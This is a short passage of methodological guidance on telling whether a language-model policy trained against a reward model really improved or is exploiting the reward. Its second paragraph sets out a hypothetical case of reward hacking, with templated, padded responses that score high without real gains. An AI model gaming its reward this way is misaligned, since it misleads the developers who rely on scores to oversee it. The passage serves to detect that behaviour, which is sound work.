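To sample the highest-scoring responses, the developer should choose those that most exceed the reference model's typical score on the same prompt. Ranking by raw score could instead select responses to prompts that get high scores whatever the response. The people reading the sample should look for repeated templates, unsupported claims and text that doesn't answer the question, and compare what they find with a random sample of the policy's responses.

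Suppose a policy's training score rises by 1.5 standard deviations, and its score from an independent reward model, built from a different base model and different data, rises by 0.9. Raters who checked the facts prefer the new responses in 58% of 400 comparisons (95% confidence interval 53% to 63%). Factual accuracy is steady, and responses are 10% longer. These results suggest that the policy really improved, but by less than the training score indicates. Now suppose instead that the independent score rose by only 0.1, raters were evenly split, responses doubled in length, and most of the top-scoring responses followed the same template. Exploitation would then be the most likely explanation.
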